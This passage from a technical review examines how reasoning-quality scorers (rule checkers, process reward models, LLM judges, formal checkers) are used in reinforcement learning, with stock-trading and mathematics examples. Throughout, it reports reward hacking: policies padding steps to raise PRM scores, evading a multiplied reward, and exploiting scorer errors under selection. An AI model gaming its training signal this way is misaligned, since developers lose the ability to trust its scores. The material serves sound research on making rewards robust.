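The evidence on language models is less direct. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgments of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome, much as human judgments do in hindsight. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines judges that can gather their own evidence. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the work because of a false warning from a supposed expert. The score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the warning. Knowing that a stock crashed could plausibly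 influence a judge in the same way.

Withholding the outcome from the judge is safer than telling the judge to disregard it, which is unlikely to be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites experiments by Lou and Sun on estimation tasks, where explicit instructions to ignore a suggested number did not fully remove its influence on GPT-4 and Gemini.

Keeping the outcome from influencing a judge can be difficult. The judge's training data may cover the period in question and include what the stock did. In subjects where the judge can work out the right answer, the response itself reveals whether it succeeded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of judges, meaning that they overlook errors in the steps and consider only whether the final result is correct. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares judges with expert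 markers on students' mathematics and finds that the judges tend to be too generous when a solution seems plausible or ends correctly. In two of its cases, the judge identified the student's main error and still gave too high a score. Hiding the final answer may help in mathematics, but a judge of a trading decision has to see the decision to tell whether it follows from the facts.

Someone also has to check whether the policy used information from after the decision, which requires access to the later evidence. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), in its audit of clinical decisions, uses a separate check for this that has access to the later evidence but does not score clinical quality. Every item of evidence has a random four-character code, so a response that cites the code of a test result not yet released clearly drew on later evidence.

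A judge's errors can correlate with luck even when it has no information about the outcome. Suppose half of the unsound decisions are to buy, in a year when most stocks rise. Unsound purchases succeed 70% of the time and unsound refusals 20%, so the average success rate is still 45%. A judge biased toward optimistic arguments might pass 60% of the unsound purchases and 20% of the unsound refusals, so its average pass rate is still 40%. But 23% of unsound decisions now earn the reward instead of 18%, and J falls from 0.26 to 0.21 even if nothing changes for sound decisions. A developer could reduce this effect by measuring returns against the market or by also training on years when prices fell.

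### Pass rates that change with the policy

A developer can measure c and d before training, but the filter will help only if those values hold as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite tests of a checker that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. If a reasoning filter deteriorated like this while still passing 80% of sound responses, d would rise from 0.32 to 0.83, and the combined J would fall from 0.30 to 0.07, below the J of the outcome alone. Those tests compared different models outside reinforcement learning, so they don't establish that training one policy has the same effect.

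Fiedler's results also suggest that pass rates depend on which model wrote the answer. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the two judges' raw verdicts scored it 11.5 and 12.7 points lower. A policy's writing may change during training as much as these two models' writing differs, so pass rates measured at the start need to be measured again.

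### What the outcome contributes when the filter is stronger

With GRPO, the first table seems to favour training on the filter alone, but this holds only while unsound responses seldom pass the filter. The figures below keep the other rates fixed and increase d, which would rise if the policy learned to write unsound reasoning that the judge accepts.

| Unsound responses that pass | J, filter alone | J, both | J, outcome alone |
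|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 100% | −0.20 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The filter alone has the highest J until about 65% of unsound responses pass it. Between 65% and about 76%, combining the filter with the outcome is best, and above that the outcome alone is best. Requiring a successful outcome as well as a pass from the filter slows learning somewhat early on, but it limits the damage if the filter fails, because a policy cannot make a stock rise by arguing for it more persuasively.

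Returns also carry information that the judge may lack. A judge can confirm that a company's orders have grown, but it may be unable to determine whether investors had already priced in the growth. Over many decisions, returns would show whether buying on such news is profitable.

Outcomes can also show that a filter has stopped working. In the worked example, decisions that pass the filter should succeed 51.7% of the time and those that fail it 47.5%. Telling these rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 1,100 decisions of each kind, all about different events, so a developer with only a few hundred outcomes could not rely on this check.

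## How reasoning quality is scored

The pass rates in the worked examples, 80% for sound decisions and 40% for unsound ones, were made up. A real filter's rates depend on its scorer's input and which faults the scorer can detect. Developers use four kinds of scorer: fixed rules, process reward models (PRMs), language models used as judges, and formal proof checkers. Each tests narrower properties that a sound argument ought to have, rather than measuring soundness directly.

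### Four properties of a sound argument

An argument has factual support if its claims agree with the documents. It is logically valid if each conclusion follows from what came before. It is consistent with the decision if it favours the choice the model made. It is complete if it covers everything in the documents that could change the decision.

Suppose a company's filings show that it has repaid a $40 million loan at 6% interest. In a note near the end, the filings also disclose that a customer responsible for 40% of its sales will not renew its contract. A model writes: "The company has repaid a $40 million loan at 6%. This saves $2.4 million a year, which will raise profit if nothing else changes. Buy." The facts match the filings, the arithmetic is right and the decision fits the argument, so the text passes on three properties. It fails on completeness because it omits the loss of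 the customer.

Other changes would break the other properties. Writing "$60 million" would break factual support, as the invented takeover did in the earlier example. Arguing that repaying a loan will bring in new orders would break validity, and ending the original argument with "Sell" would break agreement. A score that combines several properties, such as the three-way consistency score in Trade-R1, can make it hard to tell which one failed.

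### Rules

A rule-based check is a program that reads the response, and often the source documents, and returns pass or fail. It might confirm that the response has a section on risks, or that every cited document exists. It might extract each figure and search the filings for it, or compare the decision with the return the response forecasts.

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts Hong Kong court judgments and corrects its reasoning along the way. When the system flags a possible error in a compensation award, it splits the award into parts and runs Python scripts to check each part against the statutory formula and limits.

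Such rules take little compute and give consistent results, but they match text literally. If a table lists the loan as "40,000" under the heading "thousands of dollars", a search for "$40 million" will miss it, and a search for "40" may match only the customer's share of sales. A working citation may lead to a document that contradicts the claim, and a section headed "Risks" may contain nothing useful. Rules can catch many invented figures and contradictory decisions, but they are a weak test of validity, and they can test completeness only against a list that someone wrote beforehand.

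### Process reward models

A PRM gives each step of the reasoning a score between 0 and 1. To train one, a developer needs many steps with labels. If y is a step's label and r is the PRM's score, the usual loss is

$$L = -y\log r - (1-y)\log(1-r)$$

The average loss is smallest when r equals the mean label of similar steps. A PRM therefore learns whatever the labels measure, including their systematic errors.

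People can label solutions by marking each step as right, wrong or neutral. This is slow, and people make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate from *DeepSeekMath* that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known mathematics dataset, are wrong.

The cheaper way to label a reasoning step is to sample completions. A model takes the reasoning up to that step and finishes it several times, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. In mathematics this helps locate mistakes, because the success rate tends to fall after a bad step.

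Labeling steps by sampled completions largely fails when outcomes are noisy. Once a response has invented a takeover, nearly every completion will end in a decision to buy. If the stock happened to rise, the invented step gets a label close to 1. Over thousands of stocks the luck would average out, and the PRM might learn that invented takeovers succeed 50% of the time and careful readings 55%, but the outcomes already contained that five-point gap. A PRM trained only on sampled completions can assign this information to individual steps, but it cannot add the independent knowledge that a filter needs.

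Shi and colleagues give each reasoning step three labels. The first, potential, is the share of sampled completions that reach the court's actual decision. GPT-4 assigns the other two by comparing the step with the facts of the case and the court's reasoning. One measures whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic, and the other whether it moves the argument towards a judgment. The step's final score is the lowest of the three, so a step that leads to the right ruling but contradicts the evidence still scores badly. GPT-4 also sees the judgment while labelling, so its labels may show the hindsight bias described in the previous section.

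A filter usually needs one number for the whole response, so the developer has to combine the step scores. The choice matters, as these invented scores show:

| Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The mean ranks the response with one very bad step above the response with none. Adding five more harmless steps scored 0.95 would raise the flawed response's mean to 0.87. The minimum avoids this problem, but one mistakenly low step score can give a good response a low overall score. The product penalises length, since twenty steps scored 0.95 give only 0.36.

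Step scores are poorly suited to detecting omissions, however a developer combines them. Every step in the argument about the loan is correct, so a PRM could reasonably score them all highly. PRM scores can also change substantially when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Pan and colleagues point out that even a small rewording produces a sequence that was probably not in the scorer's training data, which helps explain this sensitivity.

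### Judges and rubrics

A judge receives the task, the response and a prompt that explains what to assess, and returns a verdict or a number. Sometimes it also receives the source documents or a reference answer. Without a rubric, the prompt may ask only for a mark out of ten. The judge can then consider all four properties, and a good one may notice the missing customer, but the developer does not know how much weight it gave each one. Pan and colleagues also list self-preference, where a model favours its own writing, and position bias, where the order of two responses affects which one it prefers.

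A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, a common score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the loan example, a rubric might give one point for citing the repayment, one for calculating the saving correctly and three for considering the loss of a major customer. The response would score 2 out of 5. With equal weights it would score 2 out of 3, which might be enough to pass.

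A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria are bad, and a better judge fixes only the first problem. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Gunjal and colleagues in which models scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. Similarly, to write the criterion about the customer, someone must have read the filings carefully, or at least know that such losses matter. With a general criterion such as "considers the main risks", the judge has to work out what those risks are.

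### Formal checkers

Formal checkers give the strongest guarantee that reasoning is valid, but they apply to the narrowest range of problems. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a core program that accepts a proof of a precise statement only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Barring a bug in that program, an accepted proof is valid.

The formal statement may still be wrong. If someone translates a problem into Lean with contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a valid but worthless proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that reported 4,833 faults in the formal problems and test software of five benchmarks, with mechanical proofs for 398 of them. The faults included empty statements that were too easy to prove and others that were impossible to prove. Gupta and Joshi also describe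 a system that automatically translates a model's answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Even with the formal check, only 84.5% of its approvals were right.

The same difficulty would arise with a contract or a trading argument. A formal checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from a rule and a set of facts, but someone must first establish the facts and translate the rule into formal language. Work on formally verified law, covered later, attempts some of this translation.

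### How often scorers are wrong

Researchers usually measure a scorer's errors by running it on a fixed set of responses whose correctness they already know. Cai and colleagues did this with 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the MATH-500 problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers (10.4%) and wrongly accepted none. A language model used as a verifier wrongly rejected 81 (16.2%) and wrongly accepted 168 (33.6%).

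Their examples show typical errors of each kind. The rule checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. The language model accepted a response that miscopied a simple sum and then printed empty answer boxes.

These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so they understate the error rates that matter for training. If C of the answers were correct, the language model's J was

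$$J = 1 - \frac{81}{C} - \frac{168}{500-C}$$

The appendix with these counts does not report C, but no value of C makes J larger than about 0.04, so the verifier was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Cai and colleagues report that the untrained model solves 52.0% of the benchmark. At that accuracy, the verifier would have accepted 70% of the wrong answers, and its J would be about zero, compared with 0.80 for the rule checker.

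Training results support the same conclusion. Rewards from a language-model judge raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.2% to 29.6%, while rule-based rewards raised it to 41.1%. The judge's rewards lowered the average of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 12.6% to 8.7%.

Other measurements of rule checkers find the same tendency to reject. Gupta and Joshi report the following:

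- Huang and colleagues found that when rule checkers accepted a mathematics answer, they were right at least 99% of the time, but that on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers.
- Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that a rule checker had rejected, and 38.5% were correct.
- Xin gave four configurations of common checkers the same set of correct answers in different notations. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%.

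Judges more often err by accepting bad responses than by rejecting good ones. Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Both models are older, and the large gap between them suggests that developers should test the judge they plan to use.

There are exceptions in both directions. El Mansouri and colleagues found that AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers had made the wrong responses by corrupting answers, which may have made them unusually easy to spot. Xin found a rule checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. What a scorer compares therefore matters more than whether it is a program or a language model.

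An average error rate can also hide differences between easy and hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite tests by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. A filter with this pattern of errors would withhold rewards mainly on hard problems, where good responses are already rare.

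### Why extra judges add little

If one judge is unreliable, several can vote instead, which works well when they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, make different mistakes.

The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is more like checking a claim against a filing than marking mathematics is. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people.

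For each pair of judges, Kohli measured how strongly their errors correlated. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, their vote carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten members of one family tells a researcher less than interviewing ten strangers. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

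The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (Identifying the best judge requires reference answers, which a developer may not have.)

Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences where the models' answers matched a defensible minority reading. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

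Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. Gupta and Joshi mention another study in which modeling judges' shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Nobody has tested either result inside reinforcement learning.

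A second judge removes fewer unsound responses when its errors are correlated with the first judge's than when they are independent. If two judges each pass 40% of unsound responses and their errors are independent, both will pass 16%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both will pass about 25%. A developer might gain more by adding a different kind of scorer, such as a program that searches for each quoted figure, because fluent writing can raise a judge's score but is less likely to affect the program's.

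### Evidence from outside mathematics

Most of these error rates come from mathematics, where researchers can compare a verdict with a known answer. They may not hold even in related subjects. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, rule-based checkers accepted at least 86% of correct answers in mathematics but only between 35% and 58% in general science.

These studies also mostly measure how often judges are wrong about answers. A judge that wrongly accepts a third of a model's algebra answers might be better or worse at noticing that an analyst overlooked a lost customer. Completeness is especially hard to study this way, because a mathematics solution that reaches the right answer by valid steps has usually left out nothing important.

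Some researchers have measured judges on individual rubric criteria, which is closer to what a reasoning filter does. *RubricEval*, cited by Gupta and Joshi, tested how well 18 judges could tell whether responses followed instructions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that responses met and its accuracy on criteria they failed. On the harder half of the disputed criteria, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, which corresponds to a J of 0.11 to 0.70.

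The survey also cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak judge made more false positives than false negatives (10.3% against 6.8% on medical rubrics, and 19.8% against 4.4% on scientific ones). But those tests used a panel of frontier models as the reference. If the judge and the panel share mistakes, as Kohli's models did, the comparison counts those mistakes as correct verdicts. Doctors would have to grade the same responses to find the true rates.

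## How the reasoning score enters training

A scorer's mistakes can do a little harm or a lot, depending on how the training algorithm uses the score. Developers have tried four designs: adding the score to the outcome reward, multiplying the reward by the score, adding a bonus for good reasoning only when the outcome is good, and leaving the reward unchanged but using the score to choose which rollouts to train on.

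### One stock under four designs

Let r be the outcome reward, which is 1 or 0, and q the reasoning score, between 0 and 1. Addition gives a reward of r + λq, where the developer chooses the weight λ. Multiplication gives rq. A gated bonus gives r + λrq, so the score counts only when r is 1. Selection keeps r as the reward but drops some rollouts before the update.

The table applies each design to the four rollouts from the stock example, with invented reasoning scores and λ = 1. Selection here keeps the success with the best reasoning and the failure with the worst reasoning. The last five columns give the GRPO advantages.

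| Rollout | r | q | Outcome only | Addition | Multiplication | Gated bonus | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, citing the filings | 1 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.36 | +1.63 | +1.33 | +1.00 |
| Buys, citing an invented takeover | 1 | 0.3 | +1.00 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.60 | dropped |
| Declines, citing a serious pending lawsuit | 0 | 0.8 | −1.00 | −0.40 | −0.82 | −0.97 | dropped |
| Declines, citing an invented fraud inquiry | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.36 | −0.82 | −0.97 | −1.00 |

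Only addition and selection distinguish between the two refusals. This matters when outcomes are noisy, since the lawsuit was a sound reason to decline even though the stock rose. With a λ above 2, addition would rank the sound refusal above the response based on an invented takeover. In mathematics, the same weight would let a well-written wrong answer outrank a right one.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which uses both multiplication and a gated bonus to control response length, shows that the two are mathematically equivalent when the outcome is 0 or 1. Multiplication acts as a gated penalty, since rq = r − r(1 − q). In practice, however, a successful response with poor reasoning always earns more than a failure under a gated bonus, but can earn as little as a failure under multiplication.

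Multiplying the outcome by the reasoning score fails when the outcome is negative, because worse reasoning then reduces the penalty. A 10% loss becomes −9% with a reasoning score of 0.9 but only −3% with a score of 0.3. Trade-R1 reports that its policy evaded a plain multiplied reward. The next section covers this result and the paper's formulas.

### What happens when the score is added

In tests on mathematics problems, Ye and colleagues averaged a PRM's step scores, multiplied the average by 0.8 and added it to the outcome reward. The policy's answers kept getting longer, and its entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell quickly towards zero. Accuracy ended up lower than with GRPO alone.

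They attribute this to the policy learning to raise its average by writing extra, repetitive steps. Harmless steps raise the mean, as in the earlier table of step scores, and a policy that cannot solve the problem can always add more of them, for example by restating the question.

GRPO magnifies the incentive to pad. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are wrong. Four have an average step score of 0.78, and the other four have padded theirs to 0.87. Only the padding makes their rewards differ. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the padded rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as large as the advantages for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. Reducing the weight on the score does not help in such a group, because the standard deviation shrinks with it.

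Averaging is only part of the explanation. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes a test in which the product of a PRM's step scores replaced the outcome reward entirely. An extra step can only lower a product, yet the wrong answers with high scores were generally longer and had more steps than those with low scores. The PRM itself apparently overvalued wordy, highly structured writing.

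In that test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 31.16% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 71.11% after ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed, scoring 92.00% compared with 92.33%. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in the larger model, which could have limited how far it moved, so its size may not explain the difference. Responses from the policy trained on PRM scores averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in training and 0.03 under a second PRM, so the policy had mostly learned to produce responses that the first PRM scores highly.

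VeriGate, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, uses only the outcome when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the PRM's scores when every rollout fails, since the prompt would otherwise provide no training signal under GRPO. Adding this rule to the product reward brought the small model back to 71.00% on GSM8K. The full method also gives each step credit for the scores of the steps after it, and compares these totals across the group. With the full method, the small model reached 72.10% on GSM8K and improved from 15.10% to 27.71% on AMC, a set of competition problems. The larger model gained 3.6 points on AMC and nothing on GSM8K.

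The PRM still guides much of the training. Before training, the small model failed every rollout on 45.6% of the prompts. These are the hardest prompts, and the PRM's scores matched correctness less well on harder problems.

In a market, every rollout in a group can fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If all eight rollouts decline a stock that then rises, they all fail, perhaps because they agreed and were unlucky. VeriGate would still switch to the reasoning score.

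Adding the reasoning score to the outcome reward can work as temporary guidance. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing model with a process reward of fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and 44.1% of the final model's rollouts were cut off before they finished, compared with 0.3% under outcome-only training. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely avoided these problems. On three of the four types of task, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcomes alone. On the fourth, the model improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050.

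Another repair, used in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to centre the process scores among each group's wrong answers, so that fluency cannot raise the reward for wrong answers overall. The score still ranks them against one another.

### Paying for reasoning only after success

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a gated bonus to train models to write programs. Each response earns 1 for the correct format and 1 for passing every test. Only if it passes does it also earn a reasoning score between 0 and 1. A passing program in the correct format therefore earns between 2 and 3, and a failing one earns at most 1.

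Across several programming benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO with format and test rewards, and 58.5% with the gated bonus. A mathematics model averaged 51.5% with the same reasoning scorer and 48.0% without it. Its MATH-500 score stayed at 83.0%, so the gain came from the other two benchmarks.

Given 219 pairs of reasoning samples that people had checked, the scorer ranked the better one higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a scorer this weak can therefore be useful if it only ranks responses that have already passed a reliable test.

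Fan and colleagues compared reward formulas over the first 500 training steps and found that the same scorer did harm without the gate. When they simply added the reasoning score, it rose almost to its maximum within 50 steps while performance on the programming tasks stagnated. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed let failing programs earn reasoning rewards through partial credit. This did better than addition but worse than the strict gate.

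A gate also lets a developer give reasoning a large weight. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images and text, gives 0.10 for format and 0.25 for a correct answer. It adds up to about 0.86 for steps that match a reference, but only if the answer is correct, so a wrong answer receives at most 0.10.

Even with the gate, training pushes the policy toward reasoning that the scorer rates highly. If all eight programs pass, their advantages are all zero under ordinary GRPO, but with the gated bonus they depend on differences in reasoning scores. Fan and colleagues consider this a benefit because the policy can keep improving its reasoning on problems it already solves. But GRPO also magnifies small or mistaken score differences in these groups, as it does when every answer is wrong.

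### PROF, step by step

PROF, short for Process Consistency Filter, leaves the reward as it is. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes more rollouts than the update will use. In the main experiments it wrote eight, and the update used four.
2. An answer checker marks each rollout right or wrong. A PRM scores every step, and PROF averages the scores. It subtracts 10 from the average if the response has only one step or at least 30, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking among right answers.
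3. PROF separates the right answers from the wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep, aiming for equal numbers.
4. It ranks each group separately. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest scores. For the wrong answers there are two versions: PROF-BOTH keeps those with the lowest scores, and PROF-POS chooses at random.
5. GRPO trains on the rollouts that remain, using only the outcome reward.

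The balancing rule comes from *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025), which keeps the subset of rollouts whose rewards vary most. The variance of binary rewards is largest when half the answers are right. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) also finds, by several other measures, that a 50% pass rate provides the most learning signal.

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Rollout | Answer | Average step score | PROF-BOTH |
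|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.95 | Keep |
| B | Right | 0.90 | Keep |
| C | Right | 0.80 | Drop |
| D | Right | 0.60 | Drop |
| E | Right | 0.45 | Drop |
| F | Wrong | 0.85 | Drop |
| G | Wrong | 0.50 | Keep |
| H | Wrong | 0.30 | Keep |

A and B each get an advantage of +1, and G and H each get −1. If GRPO had trained on all eight, the right answers would have received +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. F may have reasoned well and slipped at the end, so dropping it spares its good steps from a penalty. (The printed algorithm reverses the sign of the score for wrong answers and then keeps the lowest-ranked, which taken literally would keep F. The example follows the paper's description of the method.)

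Ranking the groups separately matters because wrong answers often contain several sound steps, which raise their averages. When Ye and colleagues ranked all the rollouts together, the filter removed too many wrong answers, and this version performed worst of those they compared.

The balancing rule also has a weakness when few answers are right. If only one of the eight is right, PROF keeps it whatever its score, along with three wrong ones, and the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73. The filter can remove a right answer only when at least three of the eight are right, so it often can't remove any on hard problems, where a lone right answer is most likely to be a fluke.

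### What PROF achieved

Ye and colleagues trained three models and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The blended reward, the additive one described above, did worse than GRPO on every model. It did worst on LLaMA, whose writing style differs from that of the Qwen responses the PRM was trained to score. PROF-BOTH also did slightly worse than GRPO on LLaMA. PROF-POS relies less on the PRM and improved all three models, though the gain on the 7B model was only 0.7 points.

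PROF generated twice as many rollouts as GRPO in these runs, so some of the gain could come from having more to choose from. Dropping rollouts at random while keeping the balance did only slightly better than GRPO, which suggests the scores matter. In a separate test with similar compute, PROF still led by almost two points. The researchers also tried PROF with RAFT++, a method that trains only on right answers. Doubling the rollouts from four to eight raised its average from 35.27 to 37.75, and using PROF to choose four of the eight raised it to 39.29. More sampling accounts for about three fifths of the total improvement.

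Experiments also support some of the design choices. Averaging the step scores gave an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for taking the minimum. With a smaller PRM, PROF-BOTH's accuracy fell only to 50.5%. Ranking by number of steps instead of by PRM score gave 47.6%, so PROF's gains do not come just from changing the length of the reasoning. The evidence for balancing is harder to assess. Accuracy without it was 50.6%, but the results for that version match those for PROF-POS in all but one digit across the five benchmarks, so one row may be a copying error.

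To test whether the filter removes bad reasoning, Ye and colleagues applied it to the base model's correct answers, 26.28% of which Claude had judged to have flawed reasoning. PROF dropped the half with the lowest scores, which removed 65.88% of the flawed answers, compared with about 50% for a random cut. By these figures, it kept about 56% of the sound answers and 34% of the flawed ones, a J of about 0.22, and about 18% of the answers it kept were still flawed.

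Claude found flaws in 8% of the right answers from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model. Both rates are far below 26.28%, although the questions were different. If the figures are roughly comparable, outcome rewards caused most of the reduction and the filter added a little. This makes sense in mathematics, where sound reasoning reaches the right answer much more reliably than flawed reasoning.

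PROF and ReCode both used largely reliable outcomes. Their results show how to combine a reliable outcome with a less reliable score, but not that a filter can compensate for a noisy outcome. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem contains a mistake somewhere, so ReCode's gate loses little by excluding the reasoning behind failures. If sound decisions fail 45% of the time, as in the earlier stock example, the same gate excludes nearly half of the sound reasoning.

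### Soft weights and hard filtering

A filter can also reduce a rollout's influence without removing it. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this can work better than removal. They trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key. Their checker is the one mentioned earlier, whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time.

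For each problem, the policy writes 64 responses. A second model turns the reasoning in each one into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the response's answer. A response that passes counts as several votes for its answer, and one that fails counts as a single vote. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training rewards the responses that match it.

With five votes for each verified response, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% when every response had one vote. Two votes worked nearly as well as five. Hard filtering, which counts only the verified responses, was less reliable and could lower accuracy. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's errors. It classified only 73% to 75% of responses accurately and missed 41% to 59% of correct responses.

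Suppose 40 responses give the right answer and eight agree on a wrong one. The verifier fails to turn any of the right solutions into working code, but mistakenly approves two of the wrong ones. If each approved response counts as five votes and every other response as one, the right answer still wins by 40 votes to 16. Hard filtering counts only the approved responses, so the wrong answer wins by two votes to none.

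Liao and colleagues weighted votes for a label, and it is less clear that soft weights help when a filter acts directly on rewards. Suppose a success that fails the filter earns w instead of 0. The difference in average reward between sound and unsound decisions is then

$$(1-w)\,J_{\text{both}} + w\,J_{\text{outcome}}$$

where J_both is the value when the reward requires a success and a pass, and J_outcome is the value for the outcome alone. In the earlier worked example these were 0.26 and 0.10, so a w of 0.5 gives 0.18. On this measure a soft weight always falls between the two, so it never beats the better one. It is a form of insurance. If the policy learned to get every unsound response past the filter, the hard filter's value would fall to −0.01, but the soft version's would still be 0.045. A vote can do better than either extreme because only the winning answer counts, and a moderate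 weight can correct a close vote without overturning a clear one.

### What selection costs

PROF needs more compute than GRPO because the policy generates responses that it never trains on, and the PRM has to score every response. Ye and colleagues count training on a response as three times the compute of generating it. If scoring a response takes as much compute as generating it, PROF with eight rollouts and four kept uses 28 units per prompt, compared with 16 for GRPO with four rollouts. A gated bonus needs less compute because only the successful responses have to be scored.

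Selection can also narrow the range of the policy's reasoning, for example when the judge prefers conventional arguments. Ye and colleagues name this narrowing as a risk of PROF. Outcome-based training already narrows the range, and *AGPO* (2026) points out that, as a result, a trained model may do better than the base model on its first attempt but worse when both get many attempts at the same problem.

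Some researchers therefore try to keep what a filter would discard. *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses PRM scores to find the sound part of a failed response and repairs the rest, on the grounds that discarding nearly correct responses reduces diversity. *FAPO* (2025) keeps right answers with flawed reasoning but penalises them. It found that these responses help the policy improve quickly early in training but hold it back later, which suggests that a strict filter may be more useful once the policy has learned the basics.

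Filtering by a reasoning score gives the policy an incentive to raise that score, even if the score never enters the reward. A success's effective reward is its outcome reward multiplied by its chance of being kept, and that chance depends on the score. In the example with eight rollouts, A and B become more probable because the PRM scored them highly, while C, D and E are equally correct but are not reinforced. Over many prompts, any style that raises the score will be kept more often and so spread, whether or not it makes the reasoning sounder.

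The pressure grows as selection becomes stricter. When Ye and colleagues kept four rollouts per prompt but raised the number generated from four to 16, accuracy rose and then fell. They describe this as a trade-off between better reasoning and reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the scorer's errors. PROF-POS lost accuracy only beyond 12 rollouts, later than PROF-BOTH did, which also uses the PRM to choose among wrong answers.

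## Training on market returns in finance

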